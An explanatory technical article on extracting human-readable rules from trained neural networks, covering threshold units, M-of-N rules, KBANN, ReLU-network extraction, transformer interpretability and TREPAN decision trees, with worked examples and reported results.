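# Extracting readable rules from trained neural networks and learned constraints

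## What an extracted rule is and how it is judged

Rule extraction turns a trained neural network into a set of rules that a person can read and check. During training, an algorithm adjusts a large collection of numbers, called weights, until the network's answers fit a set of examples well enough. The weights then hold whatever the network has learned, but a doctor who wants to know why the network put a patient in the high-risk group can learn little from a list of several thousand decimals. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) describes the task as taking a trained network and its training data and producing a description that people can understand and that closely approximates the network's predictions.

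Learning rules directly from the data, without a network, is often the right choice. But Craven argued that on some problems networks predict better than methods that learn rules. On those problems, extraction is an attempt to get readable rules while keeping most of the network's advantage in prediction.

### How a neuron stores a rule

The simplest network is a single threshold unit: a neuron that fires when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. Craven's example has five yes/no inputs, x1 to x5, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and the threshold is 9, so the unit fires when

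6·x1 + 4·x2 + 4·x3 + 0·x4 − 4·x5 > 9.

Write y for "the unit fires". Three if-then rules then describe the unit completely:

- if x1 and x2 and x3, then y
- if x1 and x2 and not x5, then y
- if x1 and x3 and not x5, then y

Under the second rule, x1 and x2 are true and x5 is false, which already brings the sum to 10. The rule leaves out x3 and x4 because they cannot lower the sum, so the unit fires whatever their values. The condition "not x5" is necessary because when x1, x2 and x5 are true and x3 is false, the sum is only 6 and the unit does not fire. An extracted rule that passes the first part of this check is sound, meaning that it never derives anything the model would not predict. The second part shows that the rule is as general as it can be.

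A network with yes/no inputs and a fixed list of possible answers can receive only finitely many combinations of input values, so in principle a finite set of rules can describe it exactly. The number of possible rules can still be enormous, because each input can appear in a rule as it stands, appear negated, or be left out. This gives 3ⁿ possible combinations of conditions for n inputs, or 243 for Craven's unit and about 3.5 billion for a unit with twenty inputs.

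The same unit also has a shorter description: x1 is true, and so are at least two of the three conditions "x2", "x3" and "not x5". The part after the comma is an M-of-N rule, which holds when at least M of N listed conditions are true. How simple a neuron looks therefore depends on the language of the rules. The weights are not much of a guide either, since a unit with weights 2, 1, 1, 0 and −1 and a threshold of 2.5 fires on exactly the same inputs as Craven's.

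Larger networks are much harder to read because they have layers of hidden units between the inputs and the output. Part of the difficulty is the number of weights. Craven also pointed out that the effect of one input may depend on the values of others, so nobody can judge it in isolation, and that a concept that is meaningful to people is often spread over many hidden units, each of which also helps represent several other concepts.

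### Rules, clauses and constraints

Some networks learn which combinations of values can occur together, rather than which output follows from given inputs. For example, suppose three people apply for a single job, and the yes/no variables a, b and c represent whether each of them gets it. Exactly one of the variables must be true. There are several ways to write this constraint.

| Form | The example |
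|---|---|
| If-then rule | if not a and not b, then c |
| Clauses | (a or b or c), (not a or not b), (not a or not c), (not b or not c) |
| Linear constraint | a + b + c = 1 |
| Feasible set | only a true; only b true; only c true |

An if-then rule consists of conditions and a conclusion. A clause is a list of variables or negated variables joined by "or", and it holds when at least one item is true. A constraint is a condition that every admissible solution must satisfy. Each of the four clauses is a constraint, and so is the equation, which is equivalent to all four together. The feasible set consists of all assignments that satisfy the constraints, here three of the eight possible ones.

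These forms largely translate into each other. "If not a and not b, then c" is the clause "a or b or c" with a direction added. The clause can also be written as the threshold condition a + b + c > 0.5, so a single threshold unit can store it.

The direction of a rule affects how a system uses it. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an alarm that should go off if there is a burglary or an earthquake. A designer can treat this rule as a constraint, so that networks predict the burglary, the earthquake and the alarm separately, and training penalises predictions that contradict the rule. Contradictions become rarer but can still happen. The designer can instead treat the rule as a definition. Networks then predict only the burglary and the earthquake, and the system computes the alarm from those predictions, so the alarm cannot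 contradict them.

Both designs are neural-symbolic models, which combine a neural network with logic or another explicit symbolic language. *Neural-Symbolic Computing* (d'Avila Garcez, Gori and colleagues, 2019) describes a version in which the knowledge has symbolic form and a neural network does the learning and reasoning. A designer can choose the weights so that one pass through the network carries out a given set of if-then rules, train the network further on data, and then try to extract the changed rules.

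The abbreviation ILP causes confusion in this literature because it has two meanings. d'Avila Garcez and colleagues use it for inductive logic programming, the automatic construction of a logic program from examples. A logic program is a set of if-then rules, such as "alarm if burglary" and "alarm if earthquake", and the learner usually also receives some background facts. In optimisation, ILP stands for integer linear programming, which means finding whole-number values that make a linear expression as large or as small as possible while satisfying linear constraints. Choosing the cheapest of the three job applicants subject to a + b + c = 1 is a small example. From here on, ILP means only integer linear programming, and inductive logic programming is written out in full.

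### From expert systems to a taxonomy

Rule extraction grew out of expert systems, which are programs that answer questions in a narrow field using stored knowledge, typically rules that engineers obtained by interviewing specialists. The interviewing was slow and expensive. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces rule extraction to the "connectionist expert systems" that Stephen Gallant presented in 1988, which replaced the hand-written rules with a neural network ("connectionist" was then the usual word for neural-network research).

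Gallant (1987), in *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy*, had already outlined MACIE, a program that stored its network as a table of whole numbers. MACIE drew conclusions from the table, asked the user for missing facts that would help, and justified its conclusions with if-then rules, although the table contained no such rules.

In a small example, a program chooses among three conclusions, G1, G2 and G3, using three inputs, V1, V2 and V3, each set to +1 for true or −1 for false. It picks the conclusion with the highest weighted sum. The user knows only that V2 is true, which gives running totals of 1 for G1, −3 for G2 and 4 for G3. G2 trails G3 by 7, and the two unknown inputs can change that gap by at most 2, so the program rules out G2. It then asks for V3, and concludes G1 if V3 is true and G3 if it is false, without needing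 V1. The program can thus arrive at the rule "if V2 and V3, then G1" without anyone having written it.

Gallant's reason for using a network instead of hand-written rules still holds up fairly well. His test case was fault diagnosis in an imaginary lemonade factory with eight unreliable gauges. An engineer writing rules by hand would start with something like "If one (or both??) hydrogen readings indicate a problem" (the question marks are Gallant's). Such a rule ignores the gauges further down the line, which a hydrogen fault also disturbs. The trained network used those gauges too, so it could diagnose a hydrogen fault even when both hydrogen gauges read normal, provided the other readings followed the right pattern.

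Gallant later extended this kind of bounding argument to networks with hidden units, in a procedure that Craven describes. To test a candidate rule, the procedure fixes the inputs that the rule mentions and lets all the others range over every allowed value. It calculates the lowest and highest activation that each hidden unit could reach, and uses those to bound the output activation. If the whole output range agrees with the rule's conclusion, the procedure accepts the rule. Every rule it accepts is sound, but it can reject more general rules that are also sound, because it assumes that the hidden units can all reach their extremes independently, which they cannot do in most networks.

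By the mid-1990s there were enough rule-extraction methods to need a classification scheme. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) introduced the one that lasted. The scheme's best-known part divides methods by how much they use the network's internal structure.

Decompositional extraction builds rules from a network's individual weights and units. Craven illustrates this with a toy network that has five inputs and three hidden units. The first hidden unit fires if x1 and x2 are true, the second if x2, x3 and x4 are true, and the third if x5 is true. The output fires if any hidden unit does. Substituting the hidden units' rules into the output's rule gives a rule purely in terms of inputs: the output fires if (x1 and x2) or (x2 and x3 and x4) or x5.

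Pedagogical extraction treats the network as a black box and learns rules only from its outputs. In the toy case, a pedagogical method would feed in combinations of x1 to x5, record which ones made the output fire, and look for rules that reproduce the record. It might arrive at the same description without any information about the three hidden units. Eclectic methods are intermediate, in that they examine the hidden units but produce rules that link inputs directly to outputs.

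The better approach depends on the network. Working unit by unit usually takes less computation, according to Craven, but applies to fewer kinds of network. One reason, according to *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023), is that decompositional methods assume each unit takes only discrete values after training, such as on and off, while many networks have units that can take any value in between. The 1995 scheme also sorts methods by the form of the rules, whether the network needs special training before extraction, the quality of the rules and how much computation the method needs. El Mekkaoui and colleagues reviewed 89 papers and found that most of the methods suit shallow networks, which have few layers. The number of publications fell after the 1990s and has risen again in recent years.

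### Measuring the quality of rules

For quality, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed four measures: fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Zhou gives formulas for the first two. Let X be the set of test cases and x one of them. Write R(x) for the answer that the extracted rules give, N(x) for the network's answer and h(x) for the correct answer. Then

fidelity = 1 − Prob{x in X : R(x) ≠ N(x)}

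accuracy = 1 − Prob{x in X : R(x) ≠ h(x)}

Fidelity is the share of test cases on which the extracted rules agree with the network, and accuracy is the share on which they are correct. The correct answers come from the rules that generate the data, called the ground-truth rules, if these are known, and otherwise from labelled examples.

Craven's threshold unit can show how fidelity and accuracy conflict. Suppose that the correct rule is "y whenever x1 and x2 are both true", that an extraction method finds only the first two of the unit's three rules, and that the test set contains all 32 possible inputs. The two extracted rules disagree with the unit on 2 inputs, so their fidelity is about 94%. The unit is wrong on 4 inputs, an accuracy of 87.5%, while the extracted rules are wrong on only 2, an accuracy of about 94%. Adding the third rule would raise fidelity to 100% but lower accuracy to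 87.5%. Zhou calls this conflict the fidelity-accuracy dilemma.

Fidelity also needs to be compared with a baseline. The unit fires on only 8 of the 32 inputs, so an empty rule set, under which y never holds, has 75% fidelity.

Rule extraction is consistent if retraining the network and extracting rules again produces rules that classify the test cases in the same way as the original rules, even if their wording differs.

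Comprehensibility, or readability, is how well a person can understand and use a rule set. Researchers usually measure it by counting the rules and the conditions per rule. By that measure, the M-of-N version of Craven's unit, which has one rule with four conditions, is more readable than the version with three rules of three conditions each. Readers may not find it easier, though, because they have to keep a tally of the conditions met, and only experiments with readers can settle the question.

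These measures separately assess whether the rules match the model, whether they match the ground truth, and whether a person can read them. Zhou thinks much of the field has confused the first two. Someone who uses a network to find good rules should care about accuracy and can ignore fidelity. Fidelity matters to someone studying how a particular network works, and for that purpose rules that are more accurate than the network are defective because they no longer describe it.

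Readability can come apart from both. Suppose that a model has learned the job-applicant example in the form

1.5 ≤ 2.1·a + 1.9·b + 2.0·c ≤ 2.5.

The feasible set is exactly right, because any one variable alone satisfies the bounds, while none, any two or all three violate them. Copying the inequality out of the model therefore gives a description with perfect fidelity and perfect accuracy. With three variables, a patient reader can work out that it means "exactly one", but with several hundred variables and as many inequalities, it is hard to see how anyone would. "At most one of a, b and c is true" is easy to understand but wrong, because it also allows the case in which nobody gets the job.

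## Reading rules off the weights: KBANN and M-of-N extraction

Decompositional extraction is easiest when the network starts with a structure that people understand. KBANN, which Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik developed at the University of Wisconsin in the early 1990s, builds such a network by translating an expert's roughly correct rules into units and weights, then trains it on examples to correct the weights. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, added a final step that turns the trained network back into rules.

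### Compiling rules into a network

Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate the translation with four rules:

- A if B and C
- B if not H
- B if G and not F
- C if I and J

KBANN creates one unit for each conclusion, plus an extra unit for each of the two ways of establishing B. It puts large weights on the links that correspond to conditions in the rules. For C, weights of 4 on I and J and a threshold of 6 would work, since the sum exceeds 6 only when both are true. KBANN also adds links with small weights between units the rules do not connect, so that training can learn conditions the expert forgot. Before training, the network gives the same answers as the rules.

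Extracting rules from the trained network depends on two assumptions. The first is that every unit is almost fully on or off, so that it behaves like a threshold unit. The second is that training leaves the meaning of each unit roughly intact. If the unit for C still stands for C after training, the extracted rules can use the expert's vocabulary. Towell and Shavlik examined their trained networks and found that the meanings were usually quite stable.

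### Searching for subsets of weights

The obvious way to describe a threshold unit is to look for sets of inputs that are sufficient to make it fire. Take a unit with inputs A, B, C and D, weights 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 0.1, and a threshold of 3. No single input reaches 3. Among the pairs, A and B give 4.0, A and C give 4.1, and B and C give 3.9, while every pair that includes D stays below 3. Each set of three contains a pair that already works, so it adds no new rule. This leaves three rules: the unit fires if A and B are on, if A and C are on, or if B and C are on.

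This method is called subset search. Negative weights complicate it, because for every sufficient set of positive inputs the algorithm must also find the combinations of negative inputs that could cancel it. The bigger problem is that the number of subsets doubles with each additional input, so every practical version limits the search. Saito and Nakano, who published an early version in 1988, allowed at most four conditions per rule. They still extracted more than 400 rules for one of their network's 23 outputs, according to Towell and Shavlik.

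A faster computer would solve only part of the problem, because the list of rules can itself be very long. Suppose a unit has ten inputs, each with weight 1, and a threshold of 4.5. It fires when at least five inputs are true. There are 252 ways to choose five inputs out of ten, and each needs its own if-then rule, because no other rule covers the case where only those five inputs are true. One M-of-N rule, "at least 5 of these 10", replaces all 252. The rule "at least 10 of 20" replaces 184,756 if-then rules.

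### The M-of-N algorithm

Towell and Shavlik noticed that subset search kept returning lists like this, in which many rules were fragments of a single M-of-N rule. Their algorithm therefore searches for M-of-N rules directly. It treats inputs with similar weights as interchangeable, so only the number of true inputs in each group matters. The steps below use the four-input unit as an example.

1. Cluster the weights. The algorithm starts with each weight in its own group and keeps merging the two closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other. Here 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0 end up together and 0.1 stays alone.
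2. Replace each weight by the average of its group. A, B and C now have weight 2.0 and D keeps 0.1.
3. Drop groups that make no difference. The first group can contribute 0, 2, 4 or 6, and adding 0.1 never moves any of these across the threshold of 3, so D drops out. If a group survives this test, the algorithm also runs the training examples through the network with that group switched off, and drops the group if no example needs it.
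4. Retrain the thresholds (the literature calls them biases) while holding the weights fixed, because averaging and dropping may have shifted the point at which a unit fires. In the example the threshold of 3 still works.
5. Write the unit as a rule with weights: it fires if 2.0 times the number of true inputs among A, B and C exceeds 3.
6. Simplify the rule where possible. Two true inputs give 4 and one gives only 2, so the unit fires if at least 2 of A, B and C are true.

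In this case the rule agrees with the original unit on all 16 input combinations, because the unit's weakest pair reaches 3.9 and its strongest single input reaches only 2.2, even with D's contribution.

Simplification can produce several rules for one unit. Towell and Shavlik give the example of a unit that fires if 5.1 times the number of true inputs among B, C, D and E, plus 3.5 times the number among X, Y and Z, exceeds 10. This becomes three rules, any of which makes the unit fire: at least 2 of the first group are true; at least 1 of the first group and 2 of the second are true; or X, Y and Z are all true. If a unit would need more than five rules, the algorithm leaves it as a weighted sum.

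The running time of M-of-N extraction grows roughly with the cube of the number of links per unit, while that of subset search grows exponentially. However, the extracted rules are no longer guaranteed to be sound. Averaging the weights changes the unit's behavior, and the test on training examples can remove a group of links that matters only for inputs outside the training set. Towell and Shavlik accept that the rules may fire when the network does not, or vice versa.

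### Recognising promoters in DNA

The main test used promoters, which are short stretches of DNA where an enzyme attaches to start reading a gene. The data were 106 bacterial DNA sequences, 53 of them promoters. Each sequence was 57 nucleotides long, written with the letters A, C, G and T. The starting rules came from the biological literature. They required particular letters at two binding sites, called minus-35 and minus-10 after their distance from the start of the gene, and included rules about "conformation", the twist of the DNA. The rules were so strict that they rejected all 106 sequences, which gave them an accuracy of 50%.

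After training, the network had about 3,000 links. Subset search extracted an average of 322 rules from such networks, with 1,582 conditions in total. Towell and Shavlik obtained nine rules by applying the M-of-N algorithm to a network they had trained on the whole data set. They had to shorten the subset list drastically to print it for comparison, and the shortened list classified only 75% of test sequences correctly.

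To measure accuracy on unseen sequences, they repeatedly trained on nine tenths of the data and tested on the rest. The M-of-N rules made significantly fewer errors than the rules from subset search. They also beat EITHER, a program that repairs the expert's rules directly, and C4.5, which learns a decision tree from the data without expert rules. The M-of-N rules' error rate was statistically indistinguishable from the network's.

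Fidelity was 99% for the M-of-N rules and 87% for subset search. Both figures are for training examples, so they are probably higher than they would be on new examples. The 99% may also be slightly too high for the training examples themselves, because the breakdown shows that the M-of-N rules agreed with the network on 98% of the examples it classified correctly and only 10% of those it got wrong. The rules lost fidelity by leaving out most of the network's mistakes, which is an example of Zhou's fidelity-accuracy dilemma.

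The second task was finding splice junctions, the points where cells cut unneeded stretches out of the copied genetic message. The M-of-N rules had 93% fidelity and were more accurate than the networks, though the difference was not statistically significant. C4.5 did about as well as both, so training a network and extracting rules from it did not improve accuracy on this task.

The nine promoter rules are short, but not all of them are easy to read. Towell and Shavlik themselves call them "somewhat murky". Five of the nine still contain weights. One of those has the form "3.8 times the number of matches with one pattern, plus 3.0 times the matches with a second, minus 3.0 times the matches with a third, exceeds 10". Another rule for the minus-10 site has no weights and looks simpler. It concerns three positions in the sequence and requires at least two of these three conditions:

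- C at the first position
- A at the second
- T at the third

It also requires that none of these hold:

- A or G at the first position
- C, G or T at the second
- C or G at the third

Each position holds exactly one letter, so the second prohibition forces the second letter to be A, which supplies one of the two required matches. The first letter must then be C or T and the third must be A or T, but they can't be T and A respectively. The extracted rule is correct, but a reader has to work out what it means.

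The rules were still informative. The trained network ignored conformation, and EITHER, a quite different program, had also dropped the conformation rules. This agreement gave biologists a reason to doubt that part of the theory. The extracted rules also tolerated imperfect matches at the binding sites, where the original rules required every letter to match. Towell and Shavlik suggest a physical reason: several bonds can form between the DNA and the protein, and a promoter works if enough of them do. If so, M-of-N rules suit this problem unusually well, and the good results may not carry over to other kinds of problems.

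DNA has no known ground-truth rules, so Towell and Shavlik also used two artificial problems in which robots have six features, such as head shape and whether the robot wears a tie. In the harder problem, a robot belongs to the class if exactly two of six listed conditions hold. Expressing this takes 15 ordinary if-then rules of six conditions each, while M-of-N rules need only "at least two and not at least three". They gave KBANN 15 damaged versions of the correct rule, and in seven cases the network failed to learn the task. Whenever the M-of-N algorithm found rules that classified every robot correctly, they were the ground-truth rules. The algorithm usually needed fewer training examples than the network did, apparently because dropping weak links removed accidental patterns the network had picked up from its training data.

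### When the weights do not cluster

The method works on KBANN networks because their weights start in clusters. Every condition of an expert rule receives the same large weight, and every extra link receives a small one. Training makes the weights within each group less uniform, but the groups remain recognizable. Towell and Shavlik say that networks with random starting weights violate the method's assumptions.

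Suppose a unit has weights 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 on inputs A to E, and a threshold of 7.5. No two weights are within 0.25 of each other, so clustering leaves five groups of one. Averaging has no effect, no group drops out, and Step 5 copies the unit. Step 6 can still produce five rules: A and B; A and C; A, D and E; B, C and D; B, C and E. With a few more inputs, there would be too many rules, and the output would be the original weighted sum.

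Allowing a larger distance would put all five weights in one group. Their average is 3, and the rule becomes "at least 3 of A, B, C, D and E". It wrongly excludes the cases where only A and B or only A and C are true, and wrongly includes those where only B, D and E or only C, D and E are true. Its fidelity is therefore 28 out of 32, or 87.5%, and no other choice of M does better. The rule is easy to read, but it no longer shows that A counts for five times as much as E.

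Alexander and Mozer replaced clustering with weight templates. A template is the pattern of weights that a symbolic rule would produce, such as equal weights on A, B and C and zero on D for "at least 2 of A, B, C". Their method finds the template that best matches the unit's actual weights. This avoids choosing an arbitrary cut-off distance, but for the unit with weights 5 to 1, even the best M-of-N template would be a poor match. The alternative is to train the network so that its weights form groups, an idea that neural DNF models later developed much further.

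### Guaranteed soundness and its cost

The M-of-N algorithm sacrifices soundness for brevity, whereas Garcez, Broda and Gabbay proved in *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks* (2001) that their method is sound. Their method also captures nonmonotonic rules, in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion, as when an alarm means a burglary unless somebody is testing it. It relies on a partial ordering of the network's input vectors, each of which assigns a value to every input.

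Ordering a unit's input vectors lets one test determine its output on several of them. In the unit with weights 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 0.1, all weights are positive, so switching an input from false to true raises the sum. One input vector ranks above another if it has the same true inputs plus at least one more. If the unit fires on a vector, it also fires on every vector above it. One test, with A and B true and C and D false, therefore establishes the rule "if A and B, the unit fires" for all four vectors that the rule covers. Similarly, if the unit stays off on a vector, it stays off on every vector below it. For an input with a negative weight, the ranking counts false inputs instead of true ones. The ordering is partial because some vectors are not comparable. For example, neither "only A and D" nor "only B and D" ranks above the other.

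A network with hidden units may not have such an ordering, even though each unit taken alone does. An input may raise one hidden unit's activation and lower another's. If both units feed the output with positive weights, switching that input on might turn the output either on or off.

Golea's *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying* (1996) examined how hard extraction is in general. Two limits are easy to derive. First, the extracted rules can be very long, since a single unit can require 252 or 184,756 if-then rules. Second, extraction can be as hard as satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a given list of clauses. No known algorithm solves every large instance of this problem in reasonable time. A small network of threshold units can represent any list of clauses, with one hidden unit per clause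 and an output that fires only when all the hidden units do. The clauses have a solution if the output can ever fire, which is immediately clear from a complete set of if-then rules. An extraction method that was always exact and fast would therefore also solve satisfiability quickly.

Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proves that even checking whether a given rule holds for a network is co-NP-complete. One counterexample refutes a wrong rule, but no known procedure quickly confirms every correct one, and such a procedure would also solve satisfiability quickly. The result covers M-of-N rules as well as simpler ones. It applies to networks of threshold units and to networks of ReLU units, which output their weighted sum (including a constant) if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

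Wurm's proof for ReLU networks translates a list of clauses into a network whose output reaches 1 only if all the clauses can be true at once. The rule to check, "if every input lies between 0 and 1, the output is below 1", is correct exactly when the clauses cannot all be true at once.

Hidden layers make if-then rules hard to check. For a single threshold unit, such as Craven's, one sum is enough. Gallant's interval test stays fast with hidden units, but it rejects some sound rules. By Wurm's theorem it has to, because a fast test that accepted exactly the sound rules would also solve satisfiability quickly.

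### Exact rules for ReLU networks

Older decompositional methods assumed on/off units, whereas most networks today use ReLU units, whose outputs can take many values. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) extends exact extraction to ReLU networks. Its rules are guaranteed to give the same answer as the network on every possible input (100% fidelity). The inputs must be categories, such as colours or size classes, so users have to divide numerical data into ranges first.

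Their example is a network that decides whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and its size (small, medium or big). Each of the five values has its own input, which is 1 or 0. The first hidden unit computes

ReLU(4·red + yellow + small + 2·medium + 2·big − 5).

A tomato has exactly one colour and one size, so red + yellow = 1 and small + medium + big = 1. Substituting these reduces the first hidden unit to ReLU(3·red + medium + big − 3), which is 1 for red tomatoes that are medium or big and 0 for all others. The second hidden unit reduces in the same way to ReLU(red + medium + big − 1), which has the same values. The network predicts "ripe" if the two units add up to at least 1, so the extracted rules are "ripe if red and medium" and "ripe if red and big".

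In larger networks the algorithm does this layer by layer. A ReLU unit is a linear function within each part of the input space that a rule picks out, so the algorithm stores each unit as a list of rules, each paired with the function that applies under it. To describe a unit in the next layer, the algorithm has to combine the lists of all the units that feed into it. If there are p such units with n rules each, there are up to nᵖ combinations.

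Lal and Mithal avoid most of this work by making every rule mention the features in the same fixed order. A rule that mentions a feature must also give values for all the features before it. Two rules are then compatible only if one is the beginning of the other, and their combination is the longer of the two. Every combined rule is therefore one of the original rules, so there are at most p times n of them before the new unit's threshold splits them further.

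The fixed order can make the rules hard to read. Suppose there are ten features with three values each, and the network's answer depends only on the last one. A person would state this in one line, but rules in the fixed order have to spell out the nine irrelevant features first, which takes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules unless a later step merges them. Lal and Mithal acknowledge that, in general, decompositional methods have higher fidelity but are harder to understand than pedagogical ones such as TREPAN, which learns a decision tree from the network's answers.

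Knowledge about the inputs can shorten rules without any loss. "Red and not small" replaces both tomato rules, but only because every tomato has exactly one size. The promoter rule became simpler for the same reason. According to *Propositional Rule Extraction from Neural Networks*, under weak conditions exactly one minimal set of rules describes a network's behaviour perfectly. With background knowledge, the set is no longer unique, but a simpler set often describes the behaviour perfectly too.

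Exactness is less useful to a reader when the inputs are numerical. Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, convert a ReLU network into a decision tree that preserves all of its behaviour. This works because the network is linear for any fixed pattern of active hidden units, and each path through the tree corresponds to one such pattern. Twenty hidden units have about a million conceivable patterns, although many may never occur. The conditions along a path are also inequalities over weighted sums of the inputs, so the reader still has to interpret decimal weights. The paper's second method learns a tree from the activity of the last hidden layer and works backwards to the inputs. It produced the most compact trees, while the exact conversion had higher fidelity.

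### Deep networks and transformers

One way to limit the growth in the number of rules is to avoid combining them across layers. Odense, in *Layerwise Symbolic Knowledge Extraction from Deep Neural Networks*, extracts rules for a deep network one layer at a time, so a layer's rules can refer to units in the layer before it instead of being expanded into conditions on the input. This keeps each rule set smaller, but the units in the rules have no meaningful names. KBANN's units had names such as "minus-10" because they came from an expert's rules. A rule like "if at least 3 of units 4, 17, 52 and 90 are active, then unit 8 is active" is short, but a reader learns very little from it until somebody finds out what those units respond to.

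Transformers, the networks behind current language models, make this problem worse. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) reviews attempts to reverse-engineer them. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its layers pass information through the residual stream, a shared record that each layer reads and adds to. Attention heads move information between tokens, and some of them follow patterns that are easy to put into words.

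The best-known example is the induction head. If a text has mentioned "Aunt Sally" and the word "Aunt" appears again, the head helps the model predict "Sally". One set of weights finds where the current token appeared earlier and picks out the token after it, and another set copies that token's information forward. The rule is "if X came before Y earlier in the text, and X has just appeared again, predict Y".

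This rule has variables, which the rules from KBANN and NN2Rules lack. Without them, an extractor would need a separate rule for every pair of tokens, or 2.5 billion rules for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The compact version also did not come from an algorithm that groups weights. Researchers in this field typically split the model into parts, form a hypothesis about what a part does, and test it by intervening, for instance by replacing some of the model's internal activity and observing how the output changes.

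Transformers also have ordinary layers of hidden units between the attention layers, and reading rules directly from those units tends to fail. Concepts overlap in them, as Craven described for hidden units, because the model represents more concepts than it has units. This is called superposition, and it violates KBANN's assumption that each unit has one stable meaning. The main remedy Sawant and Krejčí describe is to train a substitute for the layer, called a transcoder, whose features are each meant to represent one concept. In their example, features for "Michael Jordan" and "sport" together activate a feature for "discussion about basketball", which is close to an if-then rule with readable names. This rule describes the transcoder, so it applies to the original layer only to the extent that the two behave alike.

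## Learning a decision tree by questioning the network: TREPAN

TREPAN, from 1996, is the best-known pedagogical method, meaning it needs a network's answers but not its weights. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik treat extraction as an ordinary learning problem, with the network's behaviour as the thing to learn. The result is a decision tree, which is a series of questions about the input. Each answer leads either to another question (an internal node) or to a prediction (a leaf), and every path from the top of the tree to a leaf is an if-then rule.

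Programs such as C4.5 learn trees directly from data, so they tend to have few examples left at the deeper nodes. One of Craven and Shavlik's data sets has 303 heart patients. A tree that splits them evenly has about 38 patients at each of the eight nodes on its fourth level, and a question chosen from so few may reflect chance. TREPAN can generate artificial patients and use the network to label them.

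### How TREPAN builds a tree

1. Label the training examples. The network's answer replaces the recorded one, even where the network is wrong.
2. Pick the node to expand. TREPAN scores each waiting node by reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of all cases that arrive at the node and fidelity is the tree's agreement with the network on those cases. A node with 40% of the cases and 95% fidelity scores 0.02. A node with 10% of the cases and 70% fidelity scores 0.03, so TREPAN expands it first.
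3. Generate extra cases. TREPAN considers at least 1,000 cases before it settles on a question. If too few training examples reach the node, it draws random values for each feature, following how often those values occur in the training data, and keeps to the conditions on the path to the node. The network labels the new cases.
4. Choose a question. TREPAN finds the best question about a single feature, using C4.5's measure of how well a question separates the classes. It then tries to extend that question into an M-of-N rule, by adding a condition and either keeping M the same or raising it by one.
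5. Test each new branch. TREPAN keeps querying the network with cases that belong to the branch. The branch becomes a leaf once TREPAN is 95% confident that at least 95% of such cases get the same answer. If every answer is identical, this takes about 60 cases.
6. Stop when no nodes are waiting or the tree has 15 internal nodes.

M-of-N questions can make a tree much smaller. Craven's threshold unit, which fires if x1 is true and at least two of x2, x3 and not x5 are true, needs two M-of-N questions, while a tree that asks about one feature at a time needs six. TREPAN does not let a feature appear in two M-of-N questions on the same path, because otherwise inventing a case that fits all the conditions on the path could be a hard satisfiability problem.

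### Results on four data sets

Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5 and ID2-of-3, which both learn from the data alone. Unlike C4.5, ID2-of-3 uses M-of-N questions. The tasks were diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (with a larger and more complex data set than KBANN's), finding the parts of DNA that code for proteins, and classifying members of Congress by their votes. All percentages are for test cases. The rows on size give figures for TREPAN, C4.5 and ID2-of-3 in that order, and "conditions" counts each condition inside an M-of-N question separately.

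| | Heart disease | Promoters | Protein coding | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 303 | 468 | 20,000 | 435 |
| Network accuracy | 84.5% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 92.2% |
| TREPAN accuracy | 81.8% | 87.6% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| C4.5 accuracy | 71.0% | 84.4% | 90.3% | 89.2% |
| ID2-of-3 accuracy | 74.6% | 83.5% | 90.9% | 87.8% |
| TREPAN fidelity | 94.1% | 85.7% | 92.4% | 95.9% |
| Internal nodes | 11.8 / 17.5 / 15.7 | 9.2 / 11.2 / 12.6 | 10.0 / 155.0 / 66.0 | 11.2 / 20.1 / 19.2 |
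| Conditions | 20.8 / 17.5 / 48.8 | 23.8 / 11.2 / 47.5 | 36.0 / 155.0 / 455.3 | 20.8 / 20.1 / 77.3 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than the directly learned ones on all four tasks, and significantly so on all but promoters. ID2-of-3 could also ask M-of-N questions, so the M-of-N form alone does not explain the advantage. The gain was largest on the small heart data set and smallest on the 20,000 DNA examples. This fits the idea that invented cases help most when real ones are scarce, but four data sets are too few to be sure.

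On the protein-coding problem, TREPAN's tree had 10 internal nodes, compared with 155 in C4.5's. The difference in size was modest on the other problems, and on promoters TREPAN's tree contained twice as many conditions as C4.5's.

A tree learned without the network provides a baseline for TREPAN's fidelity. On protein coding, the C4.5 tree was wrong on 9.7% of test cases and the network on 5.9%, so they disagreed on at most 15.6%. The C4.5 tree therefore had at least 84.4% fidelity to the network. TREPAN's 92.4% is higher than that minimum, but much of it comes from both its tree and the network being right most of the time. Craven and Shavlik reported fidelity only for TREPAN, so the exact size of its advantage over C4.5 is unknown.

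A simpler procedure is to label the training data with the network's predictions and fit an ordinary tree, without inventing new cases. Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, tried this on eight data sets, mostly with networks of several hidden layers, and got fidelities between 81% and 98%. Fidelity was lowest for predicting which of 100,000 diabetes patients would return to hospital. They then trained the networks with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero and makes the weight vectors within a layer point in different directions, so that a tree can imitate the network more easily. Fidelity on the hospital data rose to 92% or 97%, depending on the version of the penalty.

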